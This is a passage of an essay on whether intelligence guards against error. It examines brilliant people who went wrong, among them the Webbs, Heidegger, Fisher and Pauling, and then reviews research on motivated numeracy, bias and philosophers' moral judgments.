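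*Fabianisme et communisme*, a French study of the Webbs, dates signs of Beatrice's change of outlook to September 1931, before she had seen the Soviet Union. When Muggeridge, who had married her niece, came home with stories of famine, she asked the Soviet ambassador, Ivan Maisky, about them and decided that Muggeridge was wrong, according to a diary entry quoted by The Spectator (1983). Maisky cultivated influential people in Britain, and *The Maisky Diaries* in the London Review of Books lists the Webbs among his contacts. The Webbs never recanted. They later dropped the question mark from their book's original subtitle, "A New Civilisation?", and in 1942, after Stalin's purges, they reprinted material from a reissue as a pamphlet (Webb and Webb, 1942).

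The philosopher Bertrand Russell had visited Soviet Russia in 1920 and shared many of the Webbs' hopes. In *The Practice and Theory of Bolshevism* (1920), he called communism necessary to the world. He toured with a British Labour delegation on a special train, with banquets and regimental bands. But he was not a delegate, so he felt free to skip some of the speeches, find neutral interpreters and talk to people in the streets and on village greens. He also met opposition politicians without Bolsheviks present. He concluded that the Bolsheviks held their doctrine as a religion, that they were certain about things nobody could be certain of, and that such fanaticism would lead to cruelty. He judged less well when he gave capitalism perhaps another fifty years of decline in the same book.

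Other contemporaries recognized flaws in the Webbs' book when it came out. In *Soviet Capitalism*, a review from the left, the World Socialist Movement criticized its "question-begging assumption" and pointed out that even Stalin had not claimed to have established communism. In *Polanyi and the Webbs*, Beira describes the alarm of the chemist Michael Polanyi, who had visited the Soviet Union four times.

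### Heidegger and Jaspers

Martin Heidegger was one of Europe's most influential philosophers when he became rector of the University of Freiburg in April 1933. He joined the Nazi Party in May. By then the government had suspended civil liberties, opened a concentration camp at Dachau and begun to dismiss Jewish professors.

Heidegger's reasons for supporting the Nazis were partly philosophical. He thought that modern people treated everything as material to calculate with and use, and that philosophers since the Greeks had forgotten the deeper question of what it means for anything to be. He believed the Germans could make a new beginning, but only as a people with a shared destiny. In his address as rector, he therefore dismissed academic freedom as merely negative and told students to bind themselves to the nation through labour, military service and knowledge. His criticism of technology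 gives no reason to support Hitler, and many readers who detest Nazism still take it seriously.

A shorter text shows more clearly what philosophical skill could do for the regime. *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* (Schwitzgebel, 2020) includes a translation of a 1935 preface by Hans Heyse, the new editor of *Kant-Studien*, a leading German philosophy journal. Heyse called the Nazi revolution a "unified metaphysical act of German life". He then raised an obvious objection, that this would place philosophy under a law alien to it. He answered that German life was deeper and truer than the modern age, so philosophy would become free by joining it. No observation could refute this reply, and a less sophisticated Nazi might never have thought of the objection.

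Quillette's *Sedentary Revolutionaries* (2019) places Heidegger among the "Conservative Revolutionaries", authoritarian nationalists who generally rejected Nazi racial theories. But he stayed in the Nazi party until 1945, and his private notebooks contain hostile passages about "world Jewry". He resigned as rector after a year and later privately called the episode a blunder, but never publicly apologised.

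His friend Karl Jaspers, also a leading philosopher, judged better. Jaspers recalled asking Heidegger in 1933 how someone as uneducated as Hitler could govern Germany. Heidegger replied that education did not matter and told him to look at Hitler's wonderful hands. The Jewish Review of Books' *National Socialism, World Jewry, and the History of Being* recounts that Jaspers, in a postwar report for Freiburg's denazification proceedings, called Heidegger one of the few professors who had helped the Nazis into power and said that such people must answer for it. Jaspers had not seen everything clearly in 1933, when he wrote Heidegger a friendly letter about the rector's address. He also had a Jewish wife, which gave him reason to pay attention to the Nazis' intentions.

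### Fisher, Penrose and the arithmetic of eugenics

R. A. Fisher founded much of modern statistics and helped to reconcile Darwin's theory with genetics. He was also a eugenicist, and he devoted about a third of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) to the decline of civilisations. He argued that ability and the tendency to have few children are both partly hereditary, and that children from small families rise more easily in society because their parents can spend more on each of them. He concluded that the upper classes collect genes for ability together with genes for low fertility, so the genes for ability gradually die out. Fisher proposed family allowances in proportion to income, so that successful people would not be worse off for having children.

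Fisher had some evidence. The 1911 census showed that professional families in Britain had fewer children than labourers' families. But researchers tested nearly all of Scotland's eleven-year-olds in 1932 and again in 1947, and the average score rose slightly. Better schooling or food could have hidden a genetic decline, so the rise did not refute him outright.

Fisher also supported voluntary sterilisation of people with mental disabilities, and here his mathematics was better than his premises. Suppose that a disability comes from a single recessive gene, which has an effect only in people who inherit it from both parents. If the gene's frequency is *q* and people mate at random, a proportion *q*² of them have the disability. If none of those people have children, the proportion in the next generation is

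(*q* / (1 + *q*))²

The geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated in 1917 that it would take thousands of years to make such a disability very rare. Fisher replied in 1924 that the early reductions would be large. For a disability that affects 1% of people, *q* is 0.1, and the number of cases falls by about 17% in one generation.

This is correct, but it matters only if one common gene causes the disability. Lionel Penrose, a psychiatrist and geneticist, studied 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester and reported in 1938 that their disabilities had many different causes. Disabilities caused by a single gene are usually rare. For one that affects 1 in 40,000 people, *q* is 0.005, and one generation of sterilisation reduces cases by only 1%. To remove the gene, a government would also have to sterilise its healthy carriers, who make up about 1% of the population. Penrose made this point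 about the hereditary disease phenylketonuria in 1946 and thought that only a lunatic would propose sterilising the carriers. He was giving his inaugural lecture as Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, Fisher's former post.

Penrose and Fisher could both do the algebra, but Penrose also knew the patients. Algebra could not establish Fisher's other premise, that a government should value some people's children more than others'. Fisher never recanted, and in the early 1950s he objected to a UNESCO statement on race because he believed that human groups differ in their innate intellectual and emotional capacities.

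### Pauling and the Mayo Clinic trials

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the chemical bond and the Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons tests. In 1970 he argued that people need far more vitamin C than doctors recommended. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but our ancestors lost this ability millions of years ago, presumably because their food contained plenty. Pauling calculated that a day's calories from raw plant foods would contain about 2.3 grams, dozens of times the official recommendation. The calculation is a reason to test large doses, but it does not show that they improve health.

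Pauling also had some clinical evidence. In a Swiss trial, children at a ski camp who took a gram of vitamin C a day had fewer days of illness. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who received vitamin C survived more than 210 days on average, compared with 50 days for 1,000 similar patients who did not receive it. But the comparison patients came from hospital records, so Cameron's patients may have been less ill when the count of days began.

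Doctors at the Mayo Clinic randomly assigned cancer patients to 10 grams of vitamin C a day or a placebo, and in 1979 they reported no benefit. Pauling objected that most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have damaged their immune systems. The objection was reasonable, and the doctors ran a second trial with 100 patients who had not had chemotherapy, but again found no benefit. Pauling then objected that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too soon, and accused them of misrepresenting his work.

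The Mayo trials left open the possibility that vitamin C helps cancer patients when it is injected. Cameron had at first given it to his patients by injection, and researchers later showed that this produces much higher levels in the blood than swallowing it. Later reviews found that regular doses make colds slightly shorter but do not prevent them in most people. Pauling took many grams a day until he died of cancer in 1994, aged 93, and he never withdrew his claims.

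### Bentham ahead of his age

Following an argument against common opinion can also lead to a better view, as it did for the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He judged every law by the pleasure and pain it caused. In 1789 he wrote that what matters in our treatment of animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. In an essay from about 1785, he applied the same test to sex between men, for which English courts could impose the death penalty. He looked for a harm that could justify the punishment. He cited Greek and Roman soldiers as evidence that it did not make men weak, and he calculated that it would not reduce the population. He concluded that the law rested on disgust. He was afraid to publish the essay, and it did not appear in full until 1978.

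Bentham's method did not always work so well. In the 1790s he proposed that a private company run hundreds of huge workhouses, seize beggars and profit from the labour of poor children.

### Four explanations

Shermer's explanation, that smart people are skilled at defending beliefs they hold for other reasons, may fit the Webbs and Fisher. Beatrice Webb's outlook was changing before she first visited the Soviet Union, and Fisher helped to found a eugenics society as a student, years before he wrote his book. But the biography of someone who formed a hypothesis early and then honestly found support for it would look similar. It is hard to tell the two apart from biographies, which is one reason psychologists study motivated reasoning in experiments.

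Confidence carried from one field into another explains some of these cases better than others. Pauling moved from chemistry to medicine, and the Webbs moved from English local government to the study of Russia, though they needed others to translate the language. According to the New York Review of Books, Beatrice knew nothing about Russia and could not imagine ways of life she did not already understand. Fisher, however, was writing about genetics, in which he was one of the world's leading experts.

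The attraction of complete systems partly explains why the Webbs misjudged the Soviet Union. They wrote in their preface that nobody could judge any part of Soviet life without understanding the whole, and that the failure of any one function was not what mattered. A reader who accepts this can explain away almost any failure, even a famine. But Bentham had a system at least as complete, and it helped him see that the law on homosexuality was cruel.

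Some intellectuals also bear few of the consequences of their ideas. The Webbs said that in retirement, "with daily bread secured", they had nothing to lose by writing the book. But Pauling took the vitamins he recommended, and Fisher followed his own advice and had eight children. Personal risk may matter less than contact with the people an idea would harm. Penrose knew patients whom eugenicists wanted to sterilise, and Jaspers was married to a woman the Nazis persecuted.

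Comparing equally able people can show that something besides intelligence mattered, but not whether more intelligence would have helped, because intelligence barely varies between them. All four failed to recant, but this shows that intelligence makes errors harder to correct only if less intelligent people recant more often.

### What a list of brilliant cranks can show

People remember Pauling's views on vitamin C because he was a famous scientist. Many people without a Nobel Prize have believed equally strange things about vitamins and been forgotten. To find out whether intelligence raises the risk of error, we would need to compare how often brilliant people and everyone else go badly wrong.

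A hypothetical example shows how misleading a list of famous errors can be. In a population of a million adults, 1,000 are brilliant, and one in ten of the others becomes a crank. Later writers remember half of the brilliant cranks but only one in 10,000 of the other cranks.

| | Brilliance halves the risk | Brilliance doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a brilliant person becomes a crank | 5% | 20% |
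| Brilliant cranks | 50 | 200 |
| Other cranks | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Remembered brilliant cranks | 25 | 100 |
| Remembered other cranks | about 10 | about 10 |
| Brilliant share of remembered cranks | 71% | 91% |

Most of the remembered cranks are brilliant in both columns, so no one could tell from the list alone whether brilliance protected people or endangered them. When brilliance halves the risk, the list leaves out 950 of the 1,000 brilliant people, who never become cranks.

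Eminent people also publish more opinions, so they have more chances to be badly wrong, even if each opinion is more likely to be right than someone else's.

### German philosophers and the Nazi Party

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, found that professional ethicists behave about as well as other professors in everyday matters. Schwitzgebel used the Nazi period to test whether philosophers might still be wiser about great moral questions. He first published his count in *Nazi Philosophers* (2010).

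His data came from George Leaman's *Heidegger im Kontext* (1993), which lists all German philosophy professors from 1932 to 1945 and summarises their dealings with the regime. In 1932, 179 of them had the habilitation, a qualification beyond the doctorate roughly comparable to tenure. Of these, 58 (32%) joined the Nazi Party or one of its paramilitary organisations, the SA and the SS. Estimates of party membership among all German professors range from 21% to 25%.

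Another 22 of the philosophers were Jewish by the Nazis' definition and could not join the party. Of the remaining 157, 37% joined. The regime dismissed, imprisoned or otherwise severely punished another 30% for their political views or Jewish family connections. The other 33% neither joined nor were severely punished, so a philosopher could often keep his post without joining. At least 30 philosophers went further than party membership required, by joining the SA or SS or working with the Nazi racial theorist Alfred Rosenberg.

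Schwitzgebel concludes only that philosophers were not especially unlikely to support Nazism. The figures would not justify saying they were more likely to, because in a group of 179, chance alone could easily move the percentage by several points. Philosophers may also have been under more pressure than other professors. Knowles, in *Categories of Complicity*, notes that the Nazi education ministry considered philosophy "ideologically critical", although the party encouraged competing visions of it rather than imposing its own.

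Membership is also a crude measure of belief. Leaman, in *Philosophy, Alfred Rosenberg and the military application of the social sciences*, points out that philosophers supported the regime through lectures, publications and public events as well. Conversely, a commenter on Schwitzgebel's 2010 post mentions Kurt Huber, who taught philosophy in Munich and joined the party in 1940, apparently to help his career. The Nazis executed him in 1943 for his part in the White Rose resistance group.

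Even with perfect figures, comparing philosophers with professors of chemistry and law would test whether philosophical training protects people from error, not whether intelligence does, because all three groups are highly intelligent. The comparison gives little sign that the training protects them. Training also did little in 1914, when, as Schwitzgebel notes, most European philosophers appear to have welcomed the First World War. Russell opposed it, and lost his post and went to prison.

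### How often and how much harm

Brilliant people could make fewer serious errors than others and still do more harm with them. In a hypothetical case, brilliance halves the risk of serious error, but each brilliant crank convinces 10,000 people while each of the others convinces one. The 50 brilliant cranks then make 500,000 converts, and the other 99,900 cranks make 99,900.

The Webbs' reputation helped their mistake spread. In 1935 *The Empirical Society*, a review in The Spectator, called their book the fullest and clearest account of Soviet communism its reviewer had seen, and praised it for showing the country as a rational society rather than a ruthless dictatorship. Pauling's fame sold a lot of vitamin C, but it also helped him persuade more than 9,000 scientists to sign a petition against nuclear tests, so the same influence can spread good conclusions.

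The harm also depends on who has power. Fisher sat on a government committee that in 1934 recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation in Britain, but Parliament never legalised it. The Nazis had already passed a compulsory sterilisation law in Germany, under which doctors sterilised about 400,000 people.

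## The gun-control data experiment: whether ability strengthens motivated reasoning

Biographies rarely reveal motivated reasoning, which is searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one already prefers. An experimenter can look for it by giving everyone the same numbers and changing only what the numbers are about. Kahan, Peters and colleagues did this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), using a table about either skin cream or gun control. They reported that the people who were best with numbers split most sharply along political lines, a result that supporters of the amplification hypothesis often cite.

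### A table that misleads at first glance

In the skin-cream version, participants read that medical researchers had tested a new cream for treating rashes. One group of patients used the cream for two weeks and another group did not. Participants saw the results and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
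|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who did not. The right method is to compare the proportion of each group that got better, which was 74.8% of those who used the cream (223 of 298) and 83.6% of those who did not (107 of 128). The cream can seem to work because most of the patients who used it got better (223 against 75), and more patients got better with it than without it (223 against 107). But the first comparison ignores the patients who did not use the cream, and the second ignores that the group using it was more than twice as large.

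Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. In a second version, they swapped the two column headings, so that the cream seems to do harm but the proportions show that it helps.

The gun-control versions used the same four numbers. Participants read that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and that researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban. The headings were "decrease in crime" and "increase in crime", again in either order. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) describes the usual mistake with these tables. If crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and in 107 without, people compare the two numbers and conclude that gun control increases crime.

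The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults in 2013, and each saw only one of the four versions. They also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which covers both mathematical ability and the habit of thinking carefully about numbers. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known one asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the right answer is five.

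### How politics changed the answers

The problem was so hard that 59% of participants got it wrong, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Numeracy helped a great deal when the table was about skin cream. Among people in roughly the top tenth on the numeracy test, 75% got that version right, compared with only 57% of equally numerate people whose table was about guns.

To measure the effect of politics, Kahan and colleagues combined each person's party and ideology into a single scale. They fitted a statistical model to everyone's answers and used it to compare typical liberal Democrats with typical conservative Republicans. The two groups did about equally well on the skin-cream problem, but on the gun-control problem people did better when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points (±10, a 95% confidence interval) among people who had answered three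 numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points (±14) among those who had answered seven correctly.

The gap grew because numeracy helped people much more when the right answer was welcome:

| Person and correct answer | Gain from high numeracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat, ban reduced crime | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican, ban increased crime | 21 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat, ban increased crime | 11 (±20) |
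| Conservative Republican, ban reduced crime | 3 (±16) |

Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. Suppose a liberal sees a table in which the shortcut suggests that the ban reduced crime. The liberal likes that conclusion, looks no further and gets the answer wrong. If the headings are swapped, the shortcut suggests that the ban increased crime. The liberal now has a reason to look again, and a numerate one will notice that the proportions show the opposite. A less numerate liberal may want to reject the conclusion just as much but not see how. If everyone had simply chosen their own party's answer without looking at the data, less numerate people would have done as well as more numerate people whenever that answer was correct, but they did not.

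On this account, the behaviour is in a sense rational. One citizen's mistake about gun control has practically no effect on crime, but a citizen who disagrees with friends and neighbours about it can lose their trust. Kahan and colleagues say such pressures are rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. On such questions, the researchers expect people who understand science well to use that understanding to get the facts right.

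### What the original result supports

The experiment is weaker evidence for amplification than its fame suggests. The more numerate partisans disagreed more, but they were not wrong more often, even when the data were unwelcome. All four estimated gains in the table are positive and average about 17 points. Numeracy therefore protected people from one kind of error, though the protection was weak or absent when the correct answer was politically unwelcome.

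The growth in the gap was also uncertain. The gap grew by 20 points, from 25 to 45, with a margin of error of 16, so the data were compatible with growth of anywhere between 4 and 36 points. The result needs replication because the low end of that range is close to zero.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Researchers who repeated the experiment tested two separate claims. One is that people read data better when the answer suits their politics. The other is that this bias is stronger in more numerate people, which Kahan and colleagues called motivated numeracy. Nearly all of these researchers found the bias, but most did not find that it grows with numeracy.

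Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, were among the first to report a failure to replicate the original result. They found a general bias that was no greater in numerate people. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned in a blog post, *Key Insight* (2017), whether the study was a convincing replication. The doubt was reasonable, because the study had only 55 participants, far too few to show whether one group is more biased than another. In the same year, Kahan and Peters reported that they had replicated the original result with 1,596 people.

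Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, replaced gun control with a strict immigration policy and asked participants whether it had made immigrants more or less radical. They planned to recruit 1,600 people, mostly British, but could afford only 746. Participants with egalitarian views did worse when the table showed that the strict policy had worked, and those with hierarchical views did better. This bias did not increase with numeracy. However, everyone had spent ten minutes researching their topic online before seeing the table, which might have affected how they approached it. The numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it would have been poor at identifying the most able participants.

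Connor and colleagues still say that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, because they use that name for the bias alone, whether or not it grows with numeracy. This makes their list of earlier successes hard to interpret. The list includes a study of 1,347 Americans by Washburn and Skitka, three studies by Khanna and Sood, and one by Nurse and Grant, who asked 504 Australians about climate change. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand later looked specifically for bias that grows with numeracy. They counted only the Australian study as an independent success, and listed six failures and three studies with mixed results.

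Persson and colleagues set their hypotheses and methods in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, published in the journal Cognition in 2021. Stagnaro and his co-authors classify its results as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists it among the studies that did not find the effect and calls the science "hardly settled".

Kahan had argued that failures to replicate his result might be due to small samples of volunteers who were not typical of the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, used a panel designed to represent the whole country, and one of the original authors agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. They gave 2,355 people Kahan's numbers with a story about gun control, health care,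 illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But each additional unit on the numeracy scale improved accuracy by practically the same amount in both cases, 11.1 points when the answer suited their politics and 11.0 when it didn't.

About a fifth of these participants saw the gun-control table, so the result for that topic alone is less precise. The bias was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, which is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Only taxation produced a result somewhat like Kahan's, and that could also be due to chance.

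In two experiments, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked participants in Britain whether German towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms had seen more or less support for Islamic extremism. The researchers compared participants who held strongly authoritarian, conservative views with those at the other end of the scale. Again both groups favoured the answer that matched their views, and numeracy did not strengthen this bias.

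| Study | Participants | Bias towards own side | Whether bias grew with numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Yes | Yes, from 25 to 45 points |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 | Yes | Not found |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Yes | Not found |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Yes, 9.3 points | No, and the estimate was close to zero |
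| Gustafsson and colleagues, experiment 1 | 974 | Yes | Not found |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, experiment 2 | 1,004 | Yes | Not found |

On balance, this evidence is now against motivated numeracy as a general effect. Several of the studies that failed to find the effect could have missed a modest one, but the largest and most representative study estimated it at almost exactly zero. Numeracy might still strengthen bias on particular topics or in particular countries. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy, Need for Cognition, and the Dark Factor of Personality* (2024) found no significant effect of numeracy on the direction of people's bias, but its data were too weak to rule one out.

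One part of the original result did reappear in Britain. Highly numerate people lost part of their advantage when the topic was political, even though they were no more partisan than anyone else. In the first experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues, they gave the right answer 88.5% of the time when the data concerned skin cream but only 68.3% of the time when it concerned prayer rooms. Less numerate people did about equally badly on both (40.8% and 47.0%). In the second experiment, the drop among highly numerate people was smaller, from 85.4% to 75.4%.

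### Making the answer easier to see

Gustafsson and colleagues also showed everyone the problem again, with help. In the first experiment, a paragraph explained the calculation and gave the percentages. Accuracy improved, but the bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because many people did not read the paragraph carefully. In the second experiment, the percentages appeared in the table. Authoritarian participants' accuracy stayed at 64.1% when the correct answer suited them and rose from 31.1% to 62.2% when it did not. The other group's gap between the two cases fell from 19 points to 13.

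No comparison group saw the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the result suggests that people accept an unwelcome answer more readily when it is easy to see. Philosophical arguments don't allow the kind of help given here, which was to put the correct percentages in the table.

### The prior-belief objection

Even if the original finding had held up, it would not have shown that a motive was at work. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), pointed out that political identity usually goes together with beliefs about the facts. When a table seems to show that gun control doesn't work, a liberal may misread it because they want gun control to work, or because they already believe it does and so doubt their first reading. If able people hold firmer factual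 beliefs, perhaps because they have read more, they will rely on them more and so look more partisan, even if they don't want to reach any particular conclusion.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose four people study a table, and each calculates that crime increased in cities with a gun ban. They know that they sometimes get such problems wrong, so they combine the calculation with what they expected the study to find. If *r* is the chance that a person reads a table correctly, Bayes' theorem gives

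odds of a decrease after reading = odds of a decrease before reading × (1 − *r*) / *r*

The more able people read tables better, but they also start with firmer beliefs.

| | Less able | More able |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading the table correctly | 70% | 80% |
| Liberal's probability of a decrease, before reading | 60% | 90% |
| Conservative's probability of a decrease, before reading | 40% | 10% |
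| Liberal's probability of a decrease, after reading | 39.1% | 69.2% |
| Conservative's probability of a decrease, after reading | 22.2% | 2.7% |
| Gap between them, after reading | 16.9 points | 66.5 points |

The more able liberal, for instance, starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a decrease. Multiplying these by 0.2 / 0.8 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69.2%. If each person chooses the answer they now think more likely, only the more able liberal gets it wrong. If the headings were swapped, only the more able conservative would. But all four used the same rule and moved towards the conclusion the table supported.

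Kahan and colleagues' own data suggest that expectations matter. A person with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points (±12) more likely to find the right answer when the data showed that the ban had increased crime than when they showed that it had decreased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected gun bans to be ineffective.

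Gustafsson and colleagues give two replies to the objection. First, participants had to say what the numbers in the table showed, not what was true about the world, so relying on earlier beliefs is a mistake whatever the reason for it. Second, people may hold those beliefs because of past motivated reasoning, for example if they chose newspapers that agreed with them. The first reply is right about anyone who has done the calculation and is sure of it. But someone who is unsure can sensibly treat a surprising result as a reason to check again, as an accountant would with an unexpected total. The second reply is plausible, but the experiment did not test how participants had formed their beliefs.

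Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs by asking people for their views before showing them the table. When they took these beliefs into account, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. An answer that matched a person's prior belief added a further 6 points. This suggests that political identity has some effect of its own. But a short survey question measures beliefs only roughly, so prior beliefs may account for more of the bias than they appear to here.

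### One-sided reasoning and the bias blind spot

The experiment with the German and American cars would lead one to expect a bias of about the same size at every level of numeracy, since myside bias there was as strong in the abler students as in the others. Studies of how people produce arguments show a similar pattern. In *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence*, Perkins, Farady and Bushey (1991) asked people to think about disputed public questions and counted the reasons they gave. People with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side, but not noticeably more for the other side. This fits the theory that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. It also means that a clever person can think for an hour and end up with more supporting reasons but no better idea of what might be wrong with them.

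People may be less biased when judging reasons than when producing them, at least when someone else supplies the alternatives. Ballarini and Sloman had participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Highly numerate people were then more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation when it contradicted their beliefs. The study had only 55 participants, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that they could recognise a good reason for an unwelcome answer even if they had not looked for one.

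Even people who could correct a bias must first suspect that they have it. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several well-known biases to participants and asked how prone they thought they and other people were to each. Participants generally saw more bias in others than in themselves. People with greater cognitive ability showed this blind spot as much as others did, and if anything slightly more.

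Ability does reduce some biases, so an able person who claims to be less biased than average could be right. But in this study, people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. The finding matters to the question of amplification mainly because someone who thinks that only their opponents reason badly has little reason to check their own reasoning and correct it, and greater intelligence does not seem to make people more suspicious of themselves.

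### Where ability improves accuracy

Outside the table experiments, there is a good deal of evidence that able people have more accurate beliefs, including about politically sensitive matters. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook examined a range of controversial scientific issues and found little partisan disagreement about most of them and very little sign of motivated reasoning. People who reasoned better tended to be closer to the scientific view.

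False news provides a more direct test. If able people use their intelligence to protect their politics, they should be more likely than others to believe false stories that suit their side. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, Not Biased*, showed true and false headlines to 3,446 Americans and gave them questions like the one about the bat and ball. People who did better on these questions were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the false ones favoured their own side.

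Those people might also have been better informed or more interested in the news, so the comparison does not show that thinking itself made the difference. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, had people judge headlines quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, then judge them again with no time limit. With more time to think, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones as before, whichever party the headlines favoured. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly use extra thought to defend their side.

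Research on conspiracy theories points the same way, but less strongly. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022) combined many studies in *Reflective Thinking Predicts Lower Conspiracy Beliefs* and found a correlation of about −0.2 between reflective thinking and belief in these theories. The correlation is weak enough that many reflective people still believe them. Brilliant people can also suspect others of bad faith when a trial goes against them, as Pauling did when he accused the Mayo Clinic doctors.

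Forecasting is perhaps the best comparison, because nobody can look up the answers in advance, but events eventually reveal them. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 political events over two years. Forecasters with greater cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds tended to be more accurate. Training in probability and working in teams that discussed rival hypotheses both helped, and the best forecasters changed their estimates often. The volunteers were more intelligent and better informed than the general public, so the results are weak evidence about people of low ability.

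These forecasters also knew that every forecast would receive a score. Scoring rewards people for looking for reasons they might be wrong, which is the part of reasoning that intelligence alone does not seem to improve. A forecaster can learn this way to predict whether a gun ban will reduce crime, but not to judge whether the reduction would justify restricting gun owners' freedom.

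## Trolley problems put to professional philosophers

Moral philosophers study questions such as how much freedom is worth giving up for safety, and nobody can score their answers either. Many of them think their years of practice at analysing arguments make their verdicts on moral cases more reliable than other people's, a claim philosophers call the expertise defence. Tobia et al. argue that this defence succeeds only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by varying the order in which people read the cases, a factor hardly anyone would call morally relevant.

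### Verdicts that depend on the order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside universities. Everyone read two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts the trolley, and in Push, someone shoves a man into its path. They rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table, with figures from Schwitzgebel (2011), gives the share of each group that rated the two acts the same.

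| Participants | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Verdicts on Switch are less stable than verdicts on Push. People who have just condemned the push tend to rate the switch lower to match, but most people who have just approved of the switch still don't approve of the push. The philosophers' shift of 19 points was about the same as other people's. The ethicists shifted by 25, but there were only 91 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Two other pairs of cases gave similar results. One contrasted a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other contrasted snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one.

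A shift of 19 points means that at least about 19% of the philosophers would have compared the cases differently if they had seen them in the other order. The rest may have had quite stable judgments. But Schwitzgebel (2015) points out that even a 20% chance of instability is worrying when an argument depends on several judgments. If five independent judgments each have an 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is only 33%.

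The philosopher Regina Rini found it odd that the order of the cases had any effect on people who already knew them. In a reply to Schwitzgebel, she wrote that when someone asks Peter Singer whether we must help the distant poor, he doesn't work out his answer afresh, because he has been writing about the question for forty years. Perhaps the philosophers who wavered had never formed an opinion about trolleys, or knew that their opinions were unsettled and would not build a theory on them.

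A second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), was designed partly to answer her. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either Push or a new one called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. On a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad, the order alone moved the average rating of Switch from 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first to 4.2 (mildly bad) when it came second.

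The order of the cases again affected philosophers about as much as non-philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, since there were many such comparisons in the study.

Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest and were less likely to rate the two acts the same, but the order affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem (77%), claimed expertise on it (20%) or claimed a stable opinion about it (40%) were no less affected. Rini doubts that claiming a stable opinion means much, because few professionals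 like to call their own opinions unstable.

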